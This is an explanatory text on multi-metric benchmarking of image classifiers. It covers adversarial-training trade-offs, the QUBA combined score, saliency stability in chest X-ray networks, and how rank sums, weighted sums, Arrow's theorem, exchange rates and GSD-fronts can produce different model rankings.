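In a comparison of adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, adversarial training raised robustness to attacks, robustness to new domains and shape bias, but lowered clean accuracy and class balance. The gain on new domains was small, from 0.60 to 0.63, and was not marked as statistically significant. This score is also a ratio, accuracy on the new domains divided by clean accuracy. A network with 80% clean accuracy and a ratio of 0.60 has 48% accuracy on the new domains. If its ratio rises to 0.63 but its clean accuracy falls below 76.2%, its accuracy on the new domains drops below 48%. *VanillaBench* found losses of clean accuracy larger than these 3.8 points, so adversarial training could well raise the robustness score while lowering accuracy on the new domains.

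Hesse and colleagues also score robustness to attacks differently from RobustBench. They take the geometric mean of the results under a quick one-step attack and under PGD. A model that keeps 64% of its accuracy under the one-step attack and 4% under PGD scores 16%, although an attacker would use PGD and leave it with 4%. They compared their score with AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions, so the choice of score probably affects individual models more than the overall pattern.

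#### Correlations across models

Across the 326 models, clean accuracy had a positive rank correlation with robustness to new domains, robustness to attacks and object focus. More accurate models also performed more evenly across classes. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are only a few trade-offs between the properties and that it is feasible to build a model that does well on most of them.

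These correlations do not predict how a robustness method will change a model's scores. Across the collection, models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust to attacks, yet adversarial training raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy. The models in the collection differ in size and training data, whereas a comparison of training methods on one network holds both fixed.

The correlations can also differ in sign between subgroups of models. Across all 326 models, robustness to attacks had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or new domains, but the correlation with both was negative among convolutional networks and positive among Transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet data, not in those trained on a much larger version.

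Hesse and colleagues also disagree with RobustART about architectures. They matched newer convolutional networks with Transformers of similar size and found equal clean accuracy, with the Transformers ahead on the other properties, including robustness to corruptions. RobustART had found convolutional networks ahead on corruptions. RobustART gave all its networks the same training, whereas Hesse and colleagues used published models trained in various ways, and they advise caution about the comparison between architectures. The two studies also used different models and corruption scores, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

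#### The QUBA score

The merged score is called QUBA, for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy. For each property i, it expresses a model's score s as a number of standard deviations σ above or below the average μ, and then takes a weighted average:

QUBA = Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Calibration error and the number of parameters count negatively because lower is better. The averages and standard deviations come from the 326 models, leaving out the top and bottom 10% on each property. They stay fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. With an average of ranks, a new model could change those scores, and the average would ignore the size of the differences between models.

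By default, the three robustness scores have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four properties 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so clean accuracy makes up about 17% of the total and robustness to corruptions less than 6%. A network gains as much from being one standard deviation smaller than average as from being three standard deviations more robust to corruptions. That trade-off may suit someone with little computing power, but probably not a hospital.

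Here are the five models with the highest scores. The robustness columns show the share of clean accuracy that each model kept.

| Model | QUBA | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | New domains | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 88 |
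| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 51 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 43 |

EVA02-B/14 ranks first overall but has the lowest robustness to attacks among the five models. Hiera-B-Plus is second despite having the lowest robustness to new domains, partly because of its excellent class balance. None of the five matches or beats another on all nine properties, so their order depends on the weight given to each property.

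Users can change those weights. Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of one property or group of properties at a time, and EVA02-B/14 ranked first in five of these versions. The top five stayed fairly stable except when they doubled class balance, which brought several Hiera models to the top. But doubling is a mild test. Someone who doesn't care about size or shape bias would set those weights to zero, and the published top five gives little idea of the ranking that would result. The project page for *Beyond Accuracy* has an interactive plot of any two properties, which is more useful for finding a model that meets two requirements.

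### Benchmarks and saliency stability

None of these benchmarks ranks training methods by saliency stability alongside clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. EasyRobust comes closest because it includes tools for drawing saliency maps with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and several other attribution methods. Mao and colleagues show example maps for a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, but they don't score the maps, so a reader can't tell whether the difference holds beyond those examples. The benchmarks by Klein and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues do score maps, but they rank attribution methods rather than training methods.

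Hesse and colleagues deliberately left explainability out of their nine properties because a score for it is tied to a particular explanation method, which might vary between networks. Elangovan and Ting found the same problem with stability across three chest X-ray networks. The problem is especially awkward for a collection that mixes convolutional networks and Transformers. EasyRobust, for example, offers a separate attribution method for Transformers that lack the spatial grids Grad-CAM needs. If two networks need different attribution methods, a difference in stability could come from either the network or the method.

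Models that share an architecture but were trained differently largely avoid this problem. A benchmark of such models, like EasyRobust's nine ResNet-50s, could add a column for saliency stability under one named attribution method. That measure would be no narrower than RobustBench's accuracy under one kind of attack.

Object focus offers a way to test a model's reasons without any saliency map. The test replaces the background of each image, once with a background from the same class and once with one from a random class:

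object focus = 1 − (accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds)

A model with 85% and 79% accuracy on the two versions has an object focus of 0.94. The score includes the same-class version because cutting and pasting an image lowers accuracy by itself. Unlike saliency stability, object focus falls when a model consistently relies on the background. It can't detect reliance on anything else, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

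Earlier research found that Transformers with self-supervised training, which needs no labels, produce attention maps that closely follow the objects in an image. But Hesse and colleagues found that self-supervised networks with only the last layer trained on labels had lower object focus than ordinary networks. They take this as a sign that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

Results on RobustBench also suggest that gradient maps can be a misleading guide to robustness. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a method from 2020, trains a network so that its gradient maps resemble real images. Etmann and colleagues had found that this resemblance tends to increase with robustness. Yet the method's entry has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% accuracy under attack, and ranks 97th out of 99.

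## Can the scores be combined into one ranking?

Several scores can be combined into one ranking, but the order depends on the formula as well as on the methods. Rajput's four chest X-ray networks show how much the formula matters. The table repeats their scores and adds embedding drift under noise, where lower is better. The last two networks use the Jacobian recipe, first without its feature penalty and then with it.

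| Arm | Clean accuracy | Worst-shift accuracy | Saliency score | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.71% | 62.50% | 0.657 | 22.54 |
| VAT | 92.55% | 81.65% | 0.611 | 13.44 |
| Penalty off | 90.22% | 66.91% | 0.643 | 16.01 |
| Penalty on | 89.10% | 69.23% | 0.628 | 9.70 |

### Combining the chest X-ray scores

The simplest rule adds up each arm's ranks, and the lowest sum wins.

| Arm | Clean | Worst-shift | Saliency | Rank sum | Drift | Sum with drift |
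|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Penalty off | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Penalty on | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The order below VAT is fragile. If another training run reversed the half-point gap in clean accuracy between the baseline and the penalty-off arm, the penalty-off arm's sum would be 7 and the baseline's would be 8.

Including drift in the total moves the penalty-on arm from last place to second and the baseline to joint last. The penalty directly targets drift, so including it favors the arm trained with that penalty. Someone who cares about steady features may still want to count drift.

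A geometric mean uses the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks. For three scores it is the cube root of their product:

baseline: (0.9071 × 0.6250 × 0.657)^(1/3) = 0.720

With a geometric mean, VAT gets 0.773 and the other two arms are practically tied at 0.729, so the baseline is now last. A geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. The highest worst-shift accuracy is 31% above the lowest, compared with 8% for saliency stability and 4% for clean accuracy, so worst-shift accuracy largely determines the order.

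Hesse and colleagues use geometric means inside some of their nine properties because, they say, metrics on different scales then contribute equally. Multiplying a score by a constant does leave the ranking unchanged, so percentages and fractions give the same result, but the scores with the widest relative spread still have the most influence. Replacing each score with its distance from 1, which turns accuracies into error rates, also changes the order. The geometric mean of those distances ranks VAT first, then the penalty-off arm, the baseline and the penalty-on arm.

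A weighted sum needs the scores on a common scale. One common choice gives the lowest arm 0 and the highest 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| Arm | Clean | Worst-shift | Saliency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Penalty off | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Penalty on | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Now give saliency a weight of w and split the rest equally between the two accuracies. The totals for the leading arms are

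VAT: 1 − w

baseline: 0.47 · (1 − w)/2 + w

These are equal at w ≈ 0.43. VAT wins when saliency has less weight than that, and the baseline wins when it has more.

No weights can put either Jacobian arm first. A hypothetical arm with scores one quarter VAT's and three quarters the baseline's would have 91.2% clean accuracy, 67.3% worst-shift accuracy and a saliency score of 0.6455, all higher than the penalty-off arm's. Its weighted total would always lie between VAT's and the baseline's, so at least one of those two must beat the penalty-off arm. An equal mixture of VAT and the baseline beats the penalty-on arm in the same way. Both Jacobian arms are still on the Pareto front, because no real arm matches either of them on every score.

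The penalty-off arm can win under other kinds of rule. If each arm is ranked by its lowest rescaled score, the penalty-off arm wins with 0.23, because every other arm is last on at least one measure and gets 0. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't let an arm's strengths make up for its weaknesses.

Rescaling also makes the trade-off between measures depend on the range of scores rather than on a deliberate choice. The clean accuracies span 3.45 points and the worst-shift accuracies 19.15, so equal weights make one point of clean accuracy count as much as 5.6 points of worst-shift accuracy. Adding an arm can change the trade-off. A fifth arm with ordinary accuracies and a saliency score of 0.197 would stretch the saliency range tenfold. The baseline would then need a saliency weight of 0.88 instead of 0.43 to overtake VAT, although neither network had changed.

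### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for merging several rankings into one has some such defect. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter whose ballot is its ranking of the models. Applied to robustness methods, Arrow's conditions are these:

- The result is a coherent ranking. It covers every pair of methods, and if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
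- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric puts A above B, the result does too.
- No single metric settles every comparison regardless of the others.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each metric orders A and B, and not on any other method.

With at least three methods and at least two metrics, no rule can meet all five conditions.

Majority voting fails to give a coherent ranking. Under this rule, A beats B if A is ahead on more metrics. Here are three methods with invented scores:

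| Method | Clean accuracy | Worst-shift accuracy | Saliency stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 94% | 60% | 0.70 |
| G | 92% | 70% | 0.60 |
| H | 90% | 65% | 0.80 |

F beats G on clean accuracy and stability, G beats H on both accuracies, and H beats F on worst-shift accuracy and stability. Each method loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no majority winner.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same cycle among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on a formal logic test, using accuracy, response time and output length as the metrics. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU, the language model evaluation that includes this test. The problem is smaller than that count suggests, because 23 models form 1,771 groups of three and a subject counts if just one group is cyclic.

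Rank sums always give a coherent ranking, but the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are included. Suppose Rajput had trained two more networks, each with a saliency score of about 0.65 and lower accuracies than all four arms. The baseline would beat both on every score, so its rank sum would stay at 7. VAT would drop from fourth to sixth on saliency, which would raise its sum from 6 to 8, and the baseline would win. With only one extra network, VAT and the baseline would tie.

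Adding a model can reverse the order of existing models on real leaderboards too. On a history test, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's time rank but not GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

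RobustBench avoids both problems by ranking methods on one metric, accuracy under attack. This breaks the fourth condition, but that matters little to a reader who cares only about attacks.

Gordienko and colleagues focus on the condition that a rule must work for every combination of rankings. Real metrics are related to one another, so some combinations may never occur. Their paper describes several patterns that rule out majority cycles when the number of metrics is odd. In one of them, any set of models contains a group that each metric puts either entirely above or entirely below the rest. The chest X-ray scores fit this pattern because every metric ranks VAT first or last among the four arms, and the baseline first or last among the other three.

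Majority voting gives a coherent order for the X-ray arms: VAT, baseline, penalty off, penalty on. But every comparison between two arms is decided by two scores to one, and voting ignores how far apart the scores are. The baseline ranks above the penalty-on arm because its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher and its saliency stability is 0.029 higher, although its worst-shift accuracy is 6.7 points lower. Counting drift as a fourth metric leaves four of the six comparisons tied.

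In the HELM tests, majority voting produced a coherent order less often when the metrics differed more in kind. It did so in 100% of cases with three measures of accuracy, but in 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Clean accuracy, worst-shift accuracy and saliency stability are probably more like the mixed set.

If the majority order is not coherent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they suggest taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group according to the application's priorities. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 gave a coherent order and another 21 had a single winner. Of the other 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

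### Using the sizes of the scores

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the methods, so it does not cover a weighted sum with fixed units. Such a sum always gives a coherent ranking, every score can affect that ranking, and adding another method cannot change the order of the first two. The difficulty is choosing the units and weights.

When the raw scores are written as fractions, VAT leads the baseline by 0.210 on the two accuracies combined and trails by 0.046 on saliency stability, so it wins a plain sum. If a different similarity measure made the saliency differences five times larger, the baseline's lead on saliency would grow to 0.230 and it would win instead. An accuracy point has a fixed meaning, one more correct answer per hundred images, but a saliency score has no such unit. Correlation, overlap and structural similarity can give the same maps scores that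 span very different ranges.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when voters give scores instead of rankings, if each voter's scale can be stretched or shifted independently and the scales can't be compared. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022), which applies Arrow's theorem to machine learning, identifies Sen's version as the closest to its own. Benchmark designers avoid the impossibility by deciding how much of one score makes up for a given loss in another, which is a judgement about what the model is for.

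Even scores in the same unit may not be comparable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, note that a one-point gain may be easier on one task than on another, and that an average then rewards progress on the easier task more. On the X-ray networks, switching from the baseline to VAT raised worst-shift accuracy by 19 points, while clean accuracy could rise by at most 9 points before reaching 100%.

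### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how far a combined ranking depends on such choices. They treat tasks, instead of metrics, as the voters. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and approaches 1 as the rankings disagree:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. The X-ray arms have rank sums of 6, 7, 8 and 9, so S is 5 and the diversity is 1 − 60/540, or 0.89. Three unrelated scores would have an average diversity of 0.67, so these three rank the arms less consistently than unrelated scores usually do, although four arms are too few to support a firm conclusion.

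Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that an irrelevant alteration can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, the alteration replaces some of a task's labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels survives, a model's expected score on the task changes from s to

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that any model gets on random labels. The order of the models on that task stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink by a factor of α. In the average, this has the same effect as multiplying the task's weight by α. Zhang and Hardt searched for the shares that reversed the most pairs of models in the final ranking.

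| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the list |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the list |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the list |

GLUE, SuperGLUE and OpenLLM all test language models. The tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE are fairly similar, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science. Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs.

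Zhang and Hardt also tested 11 benchmarks that rank each model by how often it beats another model on a task, which usually gives the same order as rank sums. They kept the top 20% of models and added whichever of the rest changed the order most. The correlation was 0.61, and in more than half of the benchmarks, one model could move at least half the length of the list.

The alterations are less trivial than the word "irrelevant" suggests. The search could replace up to 99% of a task's labels, and sometimes more. Replacing 99% is equivalent to cutting the task's weight to a hundredth, which few people would defend. A more realistic test required at least half of the labels to survive, so that no task had more than twice the weight of another. Even then, 13% of the OpenLLM pairs could reverse and one model could move 45% of the list, so the ranking still depends a lot on the weights.

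OpenLLM's diversity may also depend on the choice of models. It is close to 0.83, the average for six unrelated rankings, so the six tasks ranked the 100 models almost independently. These models were the top 100 of thousands of entries, and keeping only models with a high total score makes the component scores disagree more, as it can on RobustBench.

A robustness benchmark faces the same trade-off. One that tests five similar kinds of noise would produce a stable ranking because the five tests measure nearly the same thing. Saliency stability would add information where the rankings disagree, but the combined score would then depend more on the weight given to each measure.

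### Minimum requirements and exchange rates

A developer can avoid weights by setting a minimum for some scores and letting another score decide among the arms that qualify. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Dynaboard*, a 2021 paper on an evaluation platform for language models, give the example of an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model with 80% accuracy. Here is the same approach for the X-ray arms, with a minimum saliency score and worst-shift accuracy as the deciding score:

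| Minimum saliency score | Arms that qualify | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | All four | VAT |
| 0.62 | All except VAT | Penalty on |
| 0.64 | Baseline, penalty off | Penalty off |
| 0.65 | Baseline | Baseline |

Each of the four arms wins at some minimum, including the two that no weighted sum can rank first. Adding another arm doesn't change the order of the existing ones, because the minimum is fixed in advance. But the cut-off is sharp. Raising the minimum from 0.60 to 0.62 lowers the chosen arm's worst-shift accuracy by more than 12 points, and a second training run might change VAT's saliency score by 0.02. The choice of minimum therefore needs evidence from outside the table, such as a test of how much the maps can change before radiologists stop finding them useful.

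Dynaboard instead combines scores using exchange rates between metrics. It measures a model's performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, where robustness means that predictions stay the same after changes such as typing errors and paraphrases. It first converts the metrics so that higher is always better, for example by replacing memory used with memory saved out of 16 gigabytes. It then estimates how much of each metric users would give up for one more point of performance, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. It uses these rates to convert all the metrics into a common unit and takes a weighted average.

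By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest. Users can change the weights, and the ranking updates to match. Ma and colleagues argue that no single ranking is correct, because leaderboard readers want different things from a model.

The X-ray choice is easier to judge using exchange rates between the scores than using weights on rescaled scores. If a hospital decides that one point of worst-shift accuracy is worth half a point of clean accuracy, VAT's lead over the baseline is worth 1.84 + 19.15/2, or 11.4 points of clean accuracy. The baseline leads by 0.046 on saliency stability, so it ranks above VAT only if each 0.01 of stability is worth more than about 2.5 points of clean accuracy. A radiologist can judge whether that rate is reasonable, but would struggle to judge whether saliency deserves a weight of 0.43.

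Ma and colleagues' approach still requires a believable rate for every metric, and there is little evidence of what people would trade for more stable saliency maps. A minimum stability score may be easier to defend, since it requires only a judgement about which maps are too unstable to use.

### Fronts instead of rankings

Reporting the Pareto front requires no weights, but it may rule out very little. All four X-ray arms are on the front. This is unsurprising with so few arms, because if the three scores were unrelated, an average of 2.9 of the four arms would be on the front. Adding a fourth unrelated score would raise that average to 3.4.

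*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method between the Pareto front and a weighted sum. It compares classifiers across many datasets using an ordering called generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). A utility function assigns a value to every combination of scores. Classifier A dominates classifier B if A's average utility across the datasets is at least as high as B's under every reasonable utility function. A reasonable function must give a higher value whenever one score improves and none gets worse. For scores whose differences are meaningful, such as accuracy, it must also value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one. The GSD-front consists of the classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates.

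Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with three invented classifiers, scored on accuracy and training speed on four datasets:

| Dataset | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 is more accurate than C1 on every dataset and never slower, so C1 is not on the Pareto front. C2 and C3 are both on it, because each is more accurate than the other on two datasets. If we ignore which dataset each result came from, C2 and C3 both have fast results of 0.91 and 0.85 and a slow result of 0.75, but C3's other slow result is 0.99 and C2's is 0.96. C3 therefore does at least as well as C2 under every reasonable utility function, and it is the only classifier on the GSD-front.

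This comparison ignores which dataset each result came from, which is reasonable when future tasks are equally likely to resemble any of the four. For a developer whose task resembles dataset 4, C2 is still the better choice, with 0.96 against 0.75.

Datasets are only a sample of possible tasks, so Jansen and colleagues also provide a test of whether a classifier belongs on the front. For each competitor, they compute

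D = min over reasonable utility functions of (competitor's average utility − classifier's average utility)

If D is zero or more, the competitor dominates the classifier in the sample. A permutation test, which reassigns the observed results at random, shows how much D could vary by chance. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is not on the front, so it can be placed there only if the test rejects dominance by every competitor. If the test fails to reject dominance by even one, the result is inconclusive.

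The GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front. An earlier paper, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), used the ordering to compare classifiers on 16 datasets by accuracy, area under the curve and Brier score, which measures how close the predicted probabilities are to the outcomes. Jansen and colleagues apply the ordering to robust accuracy, which they represent by accuracy on unaltered data and how well that accuracy holds up under small changes to the inputs and to the labels.

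The approach suits saliency stability because it can use the order of a score's values without assuming that the differences between them are meaningful. It can treat the two accuracies as measurements and the saliency score as only a ranking. But the approach can't shorten the list of X-ray arms. With one dataset, some reasonable utility functions depend almost entirely on a single score, so the GSD-front is the same as the Pareto front. A benchmark would have to train every method on many datasets to benefit from the approach.

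### The case for and against a single number

The main argument for a single number is that somebody has to choose a method. A hospital that deploys VAT instead of the baseline implicitly judges the extra accuracy to be worth more than the 0.046 loss in saliency stability. Others can criticise that judgement if the weights are in a published formula, but nobody can check the weights that each reader applies to a table of separate scores. Some readers may simply sort by the first column, which gives that score all the weight.

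One reply is that a hospital needs a winner for its own purpose, not a full ranking, and a benchmark's publishers don't know that purpose. Dynaboard's compromise is a default ranking that users can change. The default still matters a great deal, since many readers will probably never change it.

Rajput argues against a single number and recommends reporting task accuracy separately from measures of internal sensitivity. A method can do well on the tests its training targets and badly on others. In another experiment, he trained a small Transformer on CIFAR-10 with three seeds per arm. The even-spread penalty discourages the features from moving in any direction, while the matched penalty focuses on the directions that PGD attacks take. The last column is a plain average of the other three.

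| Arm | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-spread penalty | 78.4% | 73.6% | 20.3% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial training | 64.7% | 62.2% | 44.6% | 57.2% |
| Matched penalty | 81.0% | 73.8% | 16.6% | 57.1% |
| Baseline | 78.0% | 50.2% | 22.2% | 50.1% |
| VAT | 77.2% | 57.6% | 11.7% | 48.8% |

The top three averages are within 0.3 points of each other, so they give no reason to prefer one network to another. Yet adversarial training gives more than twice the accuracy under attack that either penalty does, and it lowers clean accuracy by at least 13 points.

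The tie arguably results from weighting the scores equally. A developer who expects noise but no attacks would leave out the attack column, and the averages would then be 77.4% for the matched penalty, 76.0% for the even-spread penalty and 63.5% for adversarial training. This supports using a single number for a stated purpose, but it gives little support for an all-purpose ranking, because the weights would have to suit readers with opposite needs.

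A benchmark can also publish the range of weights over which its winner stays the same. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks that keep a separate average for each criterion and specify which sets of weights users may request. If one method wins under every permitted set, users don't have to agree on exact weights. On the rescaled X-ray scores, VAT ranks first whenever saliency's weight is below about 0.35, regardless of how the remaining weight is split between the two accuracies.
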